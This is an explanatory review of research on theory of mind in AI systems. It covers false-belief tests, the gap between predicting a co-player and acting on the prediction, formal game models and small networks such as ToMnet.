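# Can theory of mind be taught to AI systems, or does it emerge when they interact?

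## What theory of mind is, and three ways an AI system could acquire it

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to represent others' beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to predict or explain behaviour. A card player uses it to bluff, and a teacher uses it to work out why a pupil keeps making the same mistake. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long tried to build it into robots and game-playing programs, and since 2023 they have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have it. Developers could train an AI system to have theory of mind, or the system could pick it up from human writing or develop it by interacting with other agents.

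### From chimpanzees to the false-belief task

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

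Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage who could not reach some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on a single problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box.

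Premack and Woodruff saw that this result had other possible explanations. They could rule out that Sarah had matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, because every object appeared in every scene. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, or picked what she would do in the actor's place. Neither explanation requires her to have any idea of what the actor knows or believes, and they conceded that the experiment could not show which explanation was right.

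When a person's belief is true, an observer who looks only at the world will predict the same action as one who considers the belief, but the predictions differ when the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) explain that false beliefs make for a stronger test because the observer can predict a mistaken person's action only by understanding that it is caused by the person's mental state rather than the state of the world. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on that principle for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it for children with autism. Their version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one.

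In one false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally thinks. All false-belief tasks ask what someone will do or think when their belief about the world is out of date. In Wimmer and Perner's original, a boy called Maxi comes home to look for chocolate that his mother has moved. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of experiments on chimpanzees and found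 solid evidence that the animals understand what others want, see and know, but at that date none that they understand false beliefs.

A small change to the story makes it harder. Suppose Sally glances back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will now look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket, because Anne believes that Sally still believes the marble is there. The order of a belief is the depth of this nesting. "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" is a first-order belief, "Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket" is a second-order one, and so on. Children usually manage second-order questions about two years after first-order ones. Adults have limits too. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable.

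### Predicting others and responding to them

In the Sally-Anne task, the child is a bystander with nothing to gain from Sally's mistake. In much of social life, however, the person doing the mind-reading also has to act. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) define this difference in *Position*, which argues that current theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. Literal theory of mind is the ability to correctly answer questions about what another agent will do or believe. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. The two normally go together in humans, which is why psychologists can rely on asking questions.

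They may not in language models. Riemer and colleagues had models play a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a very simple co-player, such as one that always plays rock. (A co-player is any other agent in the same game or task, whether partner or opponent.) A sensible player would switch to paper after a few rounds and keep winning. Several open models instead chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but it earns almost none of the available points against a co-player that never varies. Yet the same models correctly predicted rock when the experimenters asked what the co-player would do next.

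The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. For literal theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues counted the share of the co-player's moves that the model predicted. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the reward that the best possible response would have earned minus the reward that the model did earn, summed over all rounds:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ), for rounds t = 1 to T

Here r\* is the reward of the best response and r is the reward the model received. With one point for a win, none for a tie and minus one for a loss, always playing the winning move gives a regret of zero, and choosing at random gives an average regret of one per round. Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its co-player's moves but had a regret of 0.97 per round, hardly better than random. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

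Knowing the co-player's next move was not enough either. When the experimenters told a later model, Llama-3 70B, what that move would be, its regret was still 0.24 per round. The regret was 0.08 for a simple learning program that kept a table of past results and started with no knowledge of the payoffs.

A model can also play well without accurately predicting its co-player's moves. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason step by step before answering, had a regret of only 0.07 but predicted 64% of the moves correctly. When the co-player responded to the model's own moves, as in tit-for-tat, the model's regret in the same game rose to 0.91.

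These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the best newer ones do much better. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested fourteen models on a game in which two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. In one condition, only the first player knows the other's profession. That player has to choose the word that fits its partner's job instead of its own, because the partner doesn't know the first player's profession. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost every time in this condition, while most other models succeeded around 20 to 30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on what its partner knew. So the gap between literal and functional theory of mind is not a fixed feature of language models, though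 it has closed very unevenly.

### Three routes

The ways a system might acquire either ability correspond loosely to the ways engineers train neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples that include the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something without a model answer to copy and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a simple rule can check the answers, for instance by comparing them with an answer key. In self-play, an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself, so its co-players change as it does.

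The most obvious route is **direct teaching**, or training aimed at the ability itself. A developer might fine-tune a language model on thousands of false-belief stories, or train a small network to predict what other agents will do. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, points out that nobody has access to the true mental states of real people, so using them as training labels looks artificial. He suggests training on the difference between the behaviour a system predicts and the behaviour it then observes. Invented stories avoid the labelling problem because their author decides what the characters believe. However, a model trained on them may learn a shortcut, a surface rule that gives the right answers on a dataset without any reasoning about minds.

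An AI system might also acquire theory of mind as a **by-product of learning from text**. People write constantly about what other people want, suspect and get wrong. A model predicting the next sentence of a story about a deceived husband will do better if it keeps track of what the husband knows. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski opened the debate about language models by claiming that something like this had happened, and that models passed children's tests although nobody had trained them to. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, critics quickly contested the strong form of the claim because the classic tests and their answers are all over the internet, so a model may have memorised them.

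An AI system could also acquire theory of mind through **interaction without instruction**, in which an agent is rewarded for winning, trading or cooperating, but not for modelling others. Cuzzolin describes a loop through which it could still learn to model them. The agent predicts what those around it will do, acts partly on that prediction, gains or loses as a result, and uses the outcome to improve its picture of them. This loop may never start if one fixed habit does well enough against every co-player, because the agent then has no reason to tell them apart.

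Real systems rarely follow only one route. A commercial chatbot goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of reinforcement learning before it interacts with another agent. If it is then good at inferring what other agents think, researchers cannot tell from its performance alone which stage produced that ability.

### What "emergent" can mean

Much of the confusion over this question arises because researchers call theory of mind in AI systems "emergent" in at least three senses. Some mean that no programmer specified how to track a belief, and the network learned its own way of doing it. Others mean that training didn't reward the ability itself, but something else, such as predicting text or winning a game. Still others mean that the ability was absent before interaction began and present afterwards. An ability can be emergent in one of these senses and not in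 another.

| System | Nobody wrote the ability in | No reward or training target named it | Absent before interaction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with hand-written rules for tracking beliefs | No | Does not apply (no training) | No |
| Language model after pretraining alone | Yes | Yes | Does not apply (no interaction) |
| Language model after fine-tuning on false-belief questions | Yes | No | Does not apply (no interaction) |
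| Small network that starts from random weights and learns by self-play, with reward only for winning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained language models that meet in a game, with no further training | Yes | Depends on their earlier training | Unknown, unless someone tested each model alone first |

The senses are easiest to confuse in groups of trained language models. If five chatbots start to anticipate one another's moves, theory of mind may have emerged from their interaction, or each chatbot may already have had it and merely found an occasion to use it. We could find out only by comparing them with the same models before the encounter or outside it.

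### Three tests

Whichever route it concerns, evidence that a system has acquired theory of mind has to face some version of the same three tests.

**Transfer** means improvement on tasks that differ from those used in training. A model trained on Sally-Anne stories shows transfer if it also answers correctly when the box is made of glass and Sally can see the marble inside. Van Duijn and colleagues report that changes this small have sharply lowered the scores of language models that did well on the standard wording. For an agent that learned by playing, the equivalent test is a co-player unlike any in its training.

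Another is **effect on action**. A system may make correct statements about others that have no influence on what it does, as the rock-paper-scissors players did. A belief intervention tests this directly. The experimenter replaces the agent's stated belief about a co-player with a random or true one and checks whether the agent's actions change. If they stay the same, the stated belief was not influencing them.

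The most demanding test asks for a **coherent causal model** that links mental states to behaviour. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" at face value and derive three requirements from it. The model must be coherent, in that it combines beliefs, desires and the costs of acting in a systematic way to predict what someone will do. It must be abstract, so that two situations with the same underlying structure get the same treatment however different they look. And it must be consistent in both directions. Suppose a system predicts that Sally, who wants her marble and believes it is in the basket, will go to the basket. If the system is then told only that Sally wants the marble and went to the basket, it should infer that she believes the marble is there. Its inferences need not resemble a human's as long as they agree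 with one another. (OpenAI's GPT-4o met the demand for coherence and fell short on the other two.)

### Is successful prediction enough?

Riemer and colleagues don't think it is fair to require a causal model. In their view, a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not the method used. A system might predict a co-player perfectly by tracking a variable that happens to correlate perfectly with what the co-player is considering, and for practical purposes that would be enough. They also argue that in reinforcement learning, systems that build an explicit model of their surroundings can express the same range of behaviour as systems that don't. Requiring an explicit model of minds would therefore make sense only if it allowed some behaviour that was otherwise impossible.

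The case on the other side is that a system can easily pass a test for the wrong reason. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) borrows an example from research on self-recognition. Experimenters put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself, nor would it make the test worthless for animals. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over language models is similar. Researchers who find theory of mind in the models mostly show that models and humans give the same answers. Those who deny it mostly alter the tasks to find out whether models and humans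 reach those answers by the same computation, so both groups can be right about what they measured.

Call (2001) described a split between primatologists who thought that chimpanzees attribute mental states and those who thought that they merely learn which cues go with which outcomes. He proposed an intermediate position, that chimpanzees learn cues but can also abstract knowledge from them and apply it to new problems. An AI system could well do the same.

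The argument about expressive power is probably weaker than it looks, because it concerns what a system could represent in principle, which is little guide to what it will learn from a limited set of examples. The rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it" gives the right answer in every ordinary version of the Sally-Anne task, but it fails if somebody telephones Sally to tell her that the object has been moved. A system that represents Sally's belief and the ways a belief can change will get the telephone case right without having seen one like it. Riemer and colleagues' position has no drawback in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors, where testers can try practically everything. Testers can't do that in open conversation, so the method behind a correct prediction is the best guide to whether the next one will also be correct.

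Cuzzolin's paper is an attempt to put the whole subject on a formal footing. He describes an observer who faces some agent in some situation, and defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a process, f, that takes an agent or a class of agents and returns a model, m. The model in turn takes a situation, e, and returns a set of "insights", o, about the agent:

f : agent → m, and m : e → o

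The insights can be of many kinds, such as whether children on the pavement who spot an ice-cream van across the road are about to cross, or why a man grimaces over his coffee. For Cuzzolin, theory of mind must explain as well as predict, which distinguishes it from, say, software that forecasts a pedestrian's path from patterns in past data. He also makes f a function of time, because the observer must keep revising its models as evidence comes in. He thinks any approach that learns once and then stops is almost certain to fail.

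The mathematical definition requires less than the discussion around it. The model m can be any mapping, so a sufficiently large lookup table of situations and correct insights would satisfy it, and the beliefs m outputs need not play any part in producing the actions it predicts. Neither mapping includes the observer's own actions, so the formula leaves out functional theory of mind, although Cuzzolin's accompanying principles do call for learning through interaction. The requirement for constant revision is more restrictive. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it can meet this requirement only through in-context inference, which means working out what a co-player is like from the current interaction without changing the weights.

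Test answers can show only indirectly whether a particular network contains a causal model, because that is a question about its internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two ways to examine those workings. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to read from the network's internal activity where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it really is. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. Researchers can then alter the encoded belief and see whether the network's answer changes with it, which is the strongest evidence available. The textbook rates both kinds of evidence as sparse for theory of mind in language models and lists none for language models acting among other agents.

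## Formal models: when it pays to model other minds

Theorists can work out when an agent gains by modelling its co-players, and when a fixed habit is good enough, before anyone trains a network. They program theory of mind into a simulated agent, have it play against agents that lack the ability, and compare the scores. The comparison also shows how many levels of reasoning about others' reasoning an agent needs. It can't show that a learning system would develop the ability by itself, because the programmers supplied it.

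### The interactive POMDP

Formal models usually start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that must act without knowing exactly what state the world is in. The agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. After every observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over its remaining moves.

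A standard example is the tiger game, in which one of two doors hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the prize and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also give up one point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door has a higher expected score than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl isn't enough for that, but two from the same side make it about 97% sure.

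An ordinary POMDP has no place for other agents except as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, gave them one. In their interactive POMDP, the agent's belief covers every combination of a state of the world and a model of the co-player:

interactive state = (state of the world, model of the co-player)

An agent's model of its co-player can be as crude as a fixed frequency for each of the co-player's actions, or it can be a complete agent that acts rationally on its own beliefs and preferences. No agent can see another's model or alter it directly, so it can change a co-player's beliefs only by doing something the co-player can observe.

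Updating such a belief takes more work than in the one-player case. Suppose two agents listen at the doors, and neither knows anything yet about where the tiger is. The first hears a growl on the left and becomes 85% sure that the tiger is there. It must also estimate what its co-player heard. The co-player heard a growl on the left with probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left, and 0.15 if it is on the right. The total probability is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so the first agent is about 75% sure that its co-player also leans left.

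Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested whether this extra work improves results. In their two-player version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one, and each agent can usually hear the other's door creak. They compared an agent that modelled its co-player with one that treated it as constant noise, opening each door 10% of the time. With one move left, the two did equally well. With two moves left, the modeller did better because it accounted for its co-player playing differently on the last move. With three left, its lead grew because it could also track the co-player's changing beliefs. In one situation, it estimated a chance of about 97% that the co-player would listen, while the other agent assumed 80%.

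### Cutting off the regress

If the co-player is a complete agent, its beliefs include models of the first agent, which include models of the co-player, and so on without end. In general, a computer can approach the exact solution but never reach it. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes three difficulties. An agent's belief covers other agents' beliefs as well as states of the world, so it can have infinitely many dimensions. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of moves the agent plans ahead. Nesting models inside one another makes both problems worse.

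The usual remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise, a level-1 agent models its co-players as level 0, and a level-*k* agent models them as level *k* − 1 or lower. If the agent considers at most M models at each level, solving the problem at level *k* requires solving on the order of Mᵏ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about ten at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, each of which is hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation further by tracking a sample of possible beliefs at each level instead of all of them, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

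An agent that truncates its reasoning at level *k* cannot represent a co-player that reasons as deeply as itself. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) pointed out in *Game Theory of Mind* that if every player's depth is limited, a player also has to work out how deeply its opponent reasons in order to respond well.

Behavioural economists cut off the regress in the same way and call this level-*k* reasoning. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, studied a game that makes the steps easy to see. Each player picks a number from 1 to 24 and scores a point for every other player who picked the number just below. If most players chose 4 last time, the obvious choice is 5. A player who expects the others to choose 5 picks 6, and a player who expects them to reason that way too picks 7.

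The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues estimated that people take about 1.5 steps of strategic reasoning on average in one-off games, which de Weerd and colleagues roughly equate with first-order theory of mind. But over a hundred rounds of the Mod game, people's choices looked more like those of simulated agents with second-order theory of mind or higher. This is suggestive at best, because it rests on two sets of histograms having similar shapes, and the simulated agents varied their play less than people did.

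### A worked example

An agent does not need nested beliefs to profit from a co-player model. Suppose it meets a co-player that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable co-player cooperates 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time, independently in each round. The agent watches two rounds and sees the co-player cooperate in both. By Bayes' rule,

P(reliable) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9

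The chance that the co-player will cooperate in the third round has therefore risen from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

Whether this is worth knowing depends on the payoffs. Let the agent choose in the third round between joining the co-player in a venture and staying out, which pays nothing. Joining pays 10 if the co-player cooperates and loses 20 if it doesn't. An agent that knows only the average should stay out, because joining would earn 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. For an agent that has watched the first two rounds, the sums look like this:

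| Co-player's first two moves | How often this happens | Probability that it is reliable | Chance that it cooperates next | Expected payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated twice | 45% | 0.90 | 0.84 | +5.2 |
| Cooperated once | 30% | 0.30 | 0.48 | −5.6 |
| Never cooperated | 25% | 0.02 | 0.31 | −10.6 |

The best policy is to join after two cooperations and otherwise stay out. It earns 0.45 × 5.2 = 2.34 points on average, while the best fixed habit earns nothing. An agent that knew the co-player's type for certain would earn 3.5.

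If the loss falls from 20 to 2, joining has a positive expected value even with an unreliable co-player (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6), so the agent should join whatever it has seen. Its inference is as accurate as before but no longer useful. The inference is also useless if the loss rises to 100, because joining then has a negative expected value even with a reliable co-player. The agent should join when the chance of cooperation exceeds loss / (gain + loss), so learning the co-player's type can change the decision only if this threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

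### When a habit is enough

The value of modelling a co-player depends on which co-players the agent meets, as well as on the payoffs. If the agent always plays with the same reliable co-player, rewards alone will teach it to join, and it will earn 7 points a round, exactly as much as an agent that models its co-player. If there are two types of co-player but each wears its own colour, the agent can learn one habit for each colour. It has to infer the type from behaviour only when its co-players vary and carry no label. Experimenters have since tested this prediction on small agents trained in a mixed pool, where an agent meets many kinds of co-player.

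Even then, an agent could learn the rule "join after two cooperations" without representing types or beliefs. Following the rule and inferring the co-player's type lead to the same action until something else changes. If the loss falls to 2, an agent that has estimated the co-player's type can recalculate at once, while an agent with only the rule has to learn a new one. A model of the co-player should therefore help as much when situations change as when co-players do.

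De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, measured this effect in a trading game. Three players need coloured chips to cross a board of coloured tiles to their goals. Two of them simultaneously offer the third a trade, and the third accepts whichever offer leaves it better off, or neither. A zero-order trader, which has no theory of mind, learns from experience which offers the third player accepts. A first-order trader also considers what the other players want.

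When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for a thousand games, a zero-order trader facing a zero-order rival gained an average of 14.8 points from negotiating, and a first-order trader gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the zero-order trader gained nothing and the first-order trader gained 22.0. The traders' abilities were the same in both conditions, but the advantage from theory of mind grew from two points to 22 when the setting was unfamiliar.

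The second figure probably overstates the benefit of modelling other minds. The zero-order trader treated every board as a separate problem, and with five colours on 25 tiles there are 5²⁵ possible boards, so it rarely saw one it had seen before. It ended up asking for all the chips and offering none. A learner that could generalise from similar boards, as neural networks do, might have discovered that players accept offers that bring them closer to their goals, and so earned part of the 22 points without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

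### How many orders repay their cost

In most simulations, first-order theory of mind is useful, but higher orders soon bring diminishing returns. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tested agents in four competitive games against opponents one order below them. Three were rock-paper-scissors and two variants with five moves. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player spends five numbered tokens over five rounds, and the higher token wins the round. A zero-order agent tracked its opponent's past moves. A first-order agent also considered what it would do in the opponent's place, a second-order agent took into account that the opponent might be doing the same, and so on. Each agent gave more weight to whichever order had predicted the opponent best.

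First-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order agents beat second-order ones only narrowly, and a fourth order brought almost no further advantage. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to how the second-order agent responds when it can no longer predict its opponent. It loses confidence in all its models and falls back on simple play, then regains confidence when the opponent adjusts, so the third-order agent faces an opponent whose play keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from representing its mental states. In Limited Bidding, where players have to plan ahead, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not replace.

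Cooperation changes when it pays to model other minds. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents of orders zero to four playing hide-and-seek, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. They then let each order spread or die out in a simulated population according to its score.

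In hide-and-seek, only agents of the highest order survived. In battle of the sexes, the population settled into a mixture of first- and second-order agents, and higher-order reasoning brought no further advantage. Zero-order agents died out in both games unless the players met only once. When Devaine and colleagues added agents that learned only which actions brought rewards, these agents survived in very short games but died out in longer ones.

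Devaine and colleagues put no penalty on deeper reasoning, so even a slight edge was enough for the highest order to take over the population in hide-and-seek. That success is compatible with the small gains in de Weerd's competitive games. If every extra order used up time or memory, the narrow lead of third-order agents could easily disappear. The result for cooperation is more striking because reasoning beyond the second order failed to spread even without a penalty.

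More reasoning can even do harm when partners cooperate. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated two players who had to invent a code. The sender knew where both players' tokens should end up on a three-by-three grid, and could tell the receiver only by moving its own token. Two zero-order players failed 771 times on average before they had a working code, which is worse than guessing. After each failure they drew different lessons from the same message, so they kept misunderstanding each other. When the receiver had first-order theory of mind and the sender had none, the average fell to 49 failures. Giving the sender first-order theory of mind as well raised it to 139.

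The best combination depended on the sender's habits. If senders preferred routes that passed through the receiver's target, as human senders tend to, a second-order sender and a first-order receiver made no mistakes. The sender could work out how the receiver would read each route, and avoided the ambiguous ones.

An advantage for one agent can also disappear when its rivals share it. In the trading game with a fixed board, two second-order rivals gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than the roughly 15 points each that two zero-order rivals gained. The second-order rivals outbid each other, so the profit went to the third player, whose average gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1.

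Deep reasoning carries a further risk if the agent misjudges its opponent. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, agents that correctly judged an opponent's sophistication could protect themselves against deception. But agents that reasoned three steps deep mistook even random behaviour for clever deception.

### The social intelligence hypothesis

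Many of these simulations come from research on human evolution. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of living in groups drove the evolution of intelligence in primates, including theory of mind. One version, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, emphasizes deception and manipulation, while another, the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis (after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky), emphasizes cooperation. De Weerd and colleagues designed their competitive games to test the Machiavellian hypothesis and their communication game to test the Vygotskian one.

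Each version passed, in that first- and second-order theory of mind helped players in some plausible games of each kind. The test is weak because it shows only that social life could have favoured the ability, and nobody knows how closely our ancestors' lives resembled hide-and-seek or a negotiation over coloured chips.

In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues tried to tie their simulation more closely to human behaviour. They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. A perfectly rational player takes at once, but most games between people end between a third and two thirds of the way through. In the simulated populations, players that reasoned a limited number of steps about each other prevailed if they sometimes made mistakes. They also evolved to overestimate how long others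 would wait, and games ended about halfway through. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit the experimental data, which makes the match with human play less impressive.

In an early evolutionary model, which Lenaerts and colleagues summarise, Dale Stahl found that a player who happens to have the right habit does as well as one who works out the right action, because selection depends only on the action. This is a reason to doubt that theory of mind gives an evolutionary advantage, but its strength depends on how stable the environment is. Lenaerts and colleagues also cite later work by Qi and Vul in which uncertainty about the game allowed agents with theory of mind to take over.

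Another objection is that social pressure may not have been the limiting factor. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, contrast the Machiavellian account with a "cognitive scaffolding" hypothesis that a species' general cognitive capacity mostly determines how sophisticated its theory of mind can become. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau also acknowledge that the depth of human theory of mind could be a by-product of selection for attention or working memory. If so, an AI system might come to model other minds by becoming more capable in general, without social pressure.

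Theory of mind also does not explain why people are kind to one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does, Devaine and colleagues' agents chose betrayal at every order of theory of mind.

### Evidence from people

Studies of children suggest that teaching and conversation both matter for developing theory of mind. Psychologists have improved young children's performance on false-belief tasks by training the children with stories and talk about what people think. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign usually pass these tasks later than deaf children of signing parents, so the delay seems to come from missing out on language rather than deafness itself. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith have argued that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, with help from people who already can.

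Adults don't always use their theory of mind. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people played repeated games against artificial agents with theory of mind. They beat the sophisticated agents when they believed they were playing another person, and lost when they believed they were gambling in a casino.

Child development is a limited guide to how AI systems might acquire theory of mind. A child learns from a few years of talk and shared activity, with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model starts from random weights, is trained on more text than any person could read, and takes part in no conversation during pretraining. Language helps children understand minds, so text could plausibly help a network too. But children get their language from people who respond to them, so we can't tell from their development whether text alone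 is enough.

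## Small networks given the task of modelling others

The simulated agents in the negotiation and hide-and-seek studies could reason about others because programmers had written the rules for it. From about 2018, researchers gave small neural networks the same task but had them learn the rules through training. The researchers built the task into the network's design, the reward, or labels that gave the right answer about another agent's mind. The networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, and most of their worlds were grids of little more than a hundred squares. These studies are still useful evidence because the experimenters controlled everything the networks learned from.

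### ToMnet, a network that watches

At the AI company DeepMind, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict what other artificial agents would do. The agents moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares that contained walls and four coloured objects. Each agent preferred one colour, and its episode ended when it consumed an object. Nobody told ToMnet what an agent preferred, how far it could see or how it chose its moves. ToMnet worked in three steps:

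1. A "character net" processed several of the agent's past episodes and condensed them into an embedding, a short list of numbers that stands for what kind of agent it is.
2. A "mental state net" processed the current episode up to that point and produced another embedding, for the agent's present state of mind.
3. A "prediction net" combined both embeddings with the current layout of the grid. It predicted the agent's next move, the object it would end up consuming and the squares it would pass through.

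Training adjusted all three parts of ToMnet together to bring its predictions closer to what the agents did. It used no labels for what the embeddings should contain. Because ToMnet was trained on many agents, it could learn what they had in common and how to identify a new agent's peculiarities from a few episodes.

In one experiment, some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet's average error in predicting the next move of unfamiliar agents was 0.73 with both embeddings, 0.86 with only the character embedding, 0.98 with only the mental state embedding and 1.12 with neither. One version also sorted the agents without memory into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about, those that explored by following the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left.

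### The false-belief test in a gridworld

To give agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues rewarded them for visiting a square marked with a star before they consumed their preferred object. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly change places. Each agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. If the objects changed places out of view, the agent kept heading for where it had last seen its preferred object.

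The experimenters then staged a Sally-Anne test. They steered an agent past its preferred blue object to the star, and either swapped the objects or left them alone. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including any swap outside the agent's view. It correctly predicted that the agent would be much less likely to turn back if the swap happened in view, but would return to the blue object's old location if the swap happened out of sight.

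An agent could see no further than two squares, but ToMnet predicted that swaps somewhat further away would still have some influence on its behaviour, as one would expect if the network had learned a rough rule about distance.

Even a version of ToMnet trained without swaps made predictions that followed the same pattern, so it can't have memorised how agents behave after a swap they didn't see. This is a modest case of transfer, but it doesn't prove that the network represented beliefs. It could instead have learned from ordinary episodes that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move.

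Until then, ToMnet could predict only behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and used these reports as labels for ToMnet. It learned to predict them, including reports of false beliefs. The reports were a separate output that did not affect the agents' moves, so this part of the experiment did not test whether ToMnet had learned how beliefs cause actions.

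The larger limit is that ToMnet never acts, so the experiments tested only its literal theory of mind. It was also given the entire grid, so it never had to infer what information another agent might have that it lacked. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged both limits and proposed putting ToMnet inside agents that have to interact with others.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two later networks, ToMnet-G and Trait-ToM, that keep the three-part design. *ToMCAT* (2025) gives a similar module to agents that work in teams. Because teammates react to what an agent does, the module also uses the agent's own profile to make its predictions.

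Later systems also start from a higher baseline. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a Sally-Anne test in the cooking game Overcooked, where cupboards hide their contents. The agent scored 0.74 before any training in modelling others and 0.88 afterwards, and a rival method matched the higher score.

### Acting on what another agent can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on a task adapted from an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee went for food that a dominant one couldn't see. The learning agent gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant agent's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it.

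After 20 million steps of training, the best agent took the food in 93% of cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99% of cases where it wasn't. Labash and colleagues built four types of agent, and in three of them a probe could also reliably detect whether the dominant agent saw the food.

The four types differed in whether the agent saw the world as a map or from its own position, and in whether it moved by compass direction or relative to where it was facing. Only the agent that both saw and moved from its own point of view learned the task well. But when Labash and colleagues trained networks just to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food, the map worked better. A network given the map was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data, while one given the agent's own view reached about 83% after twenty.

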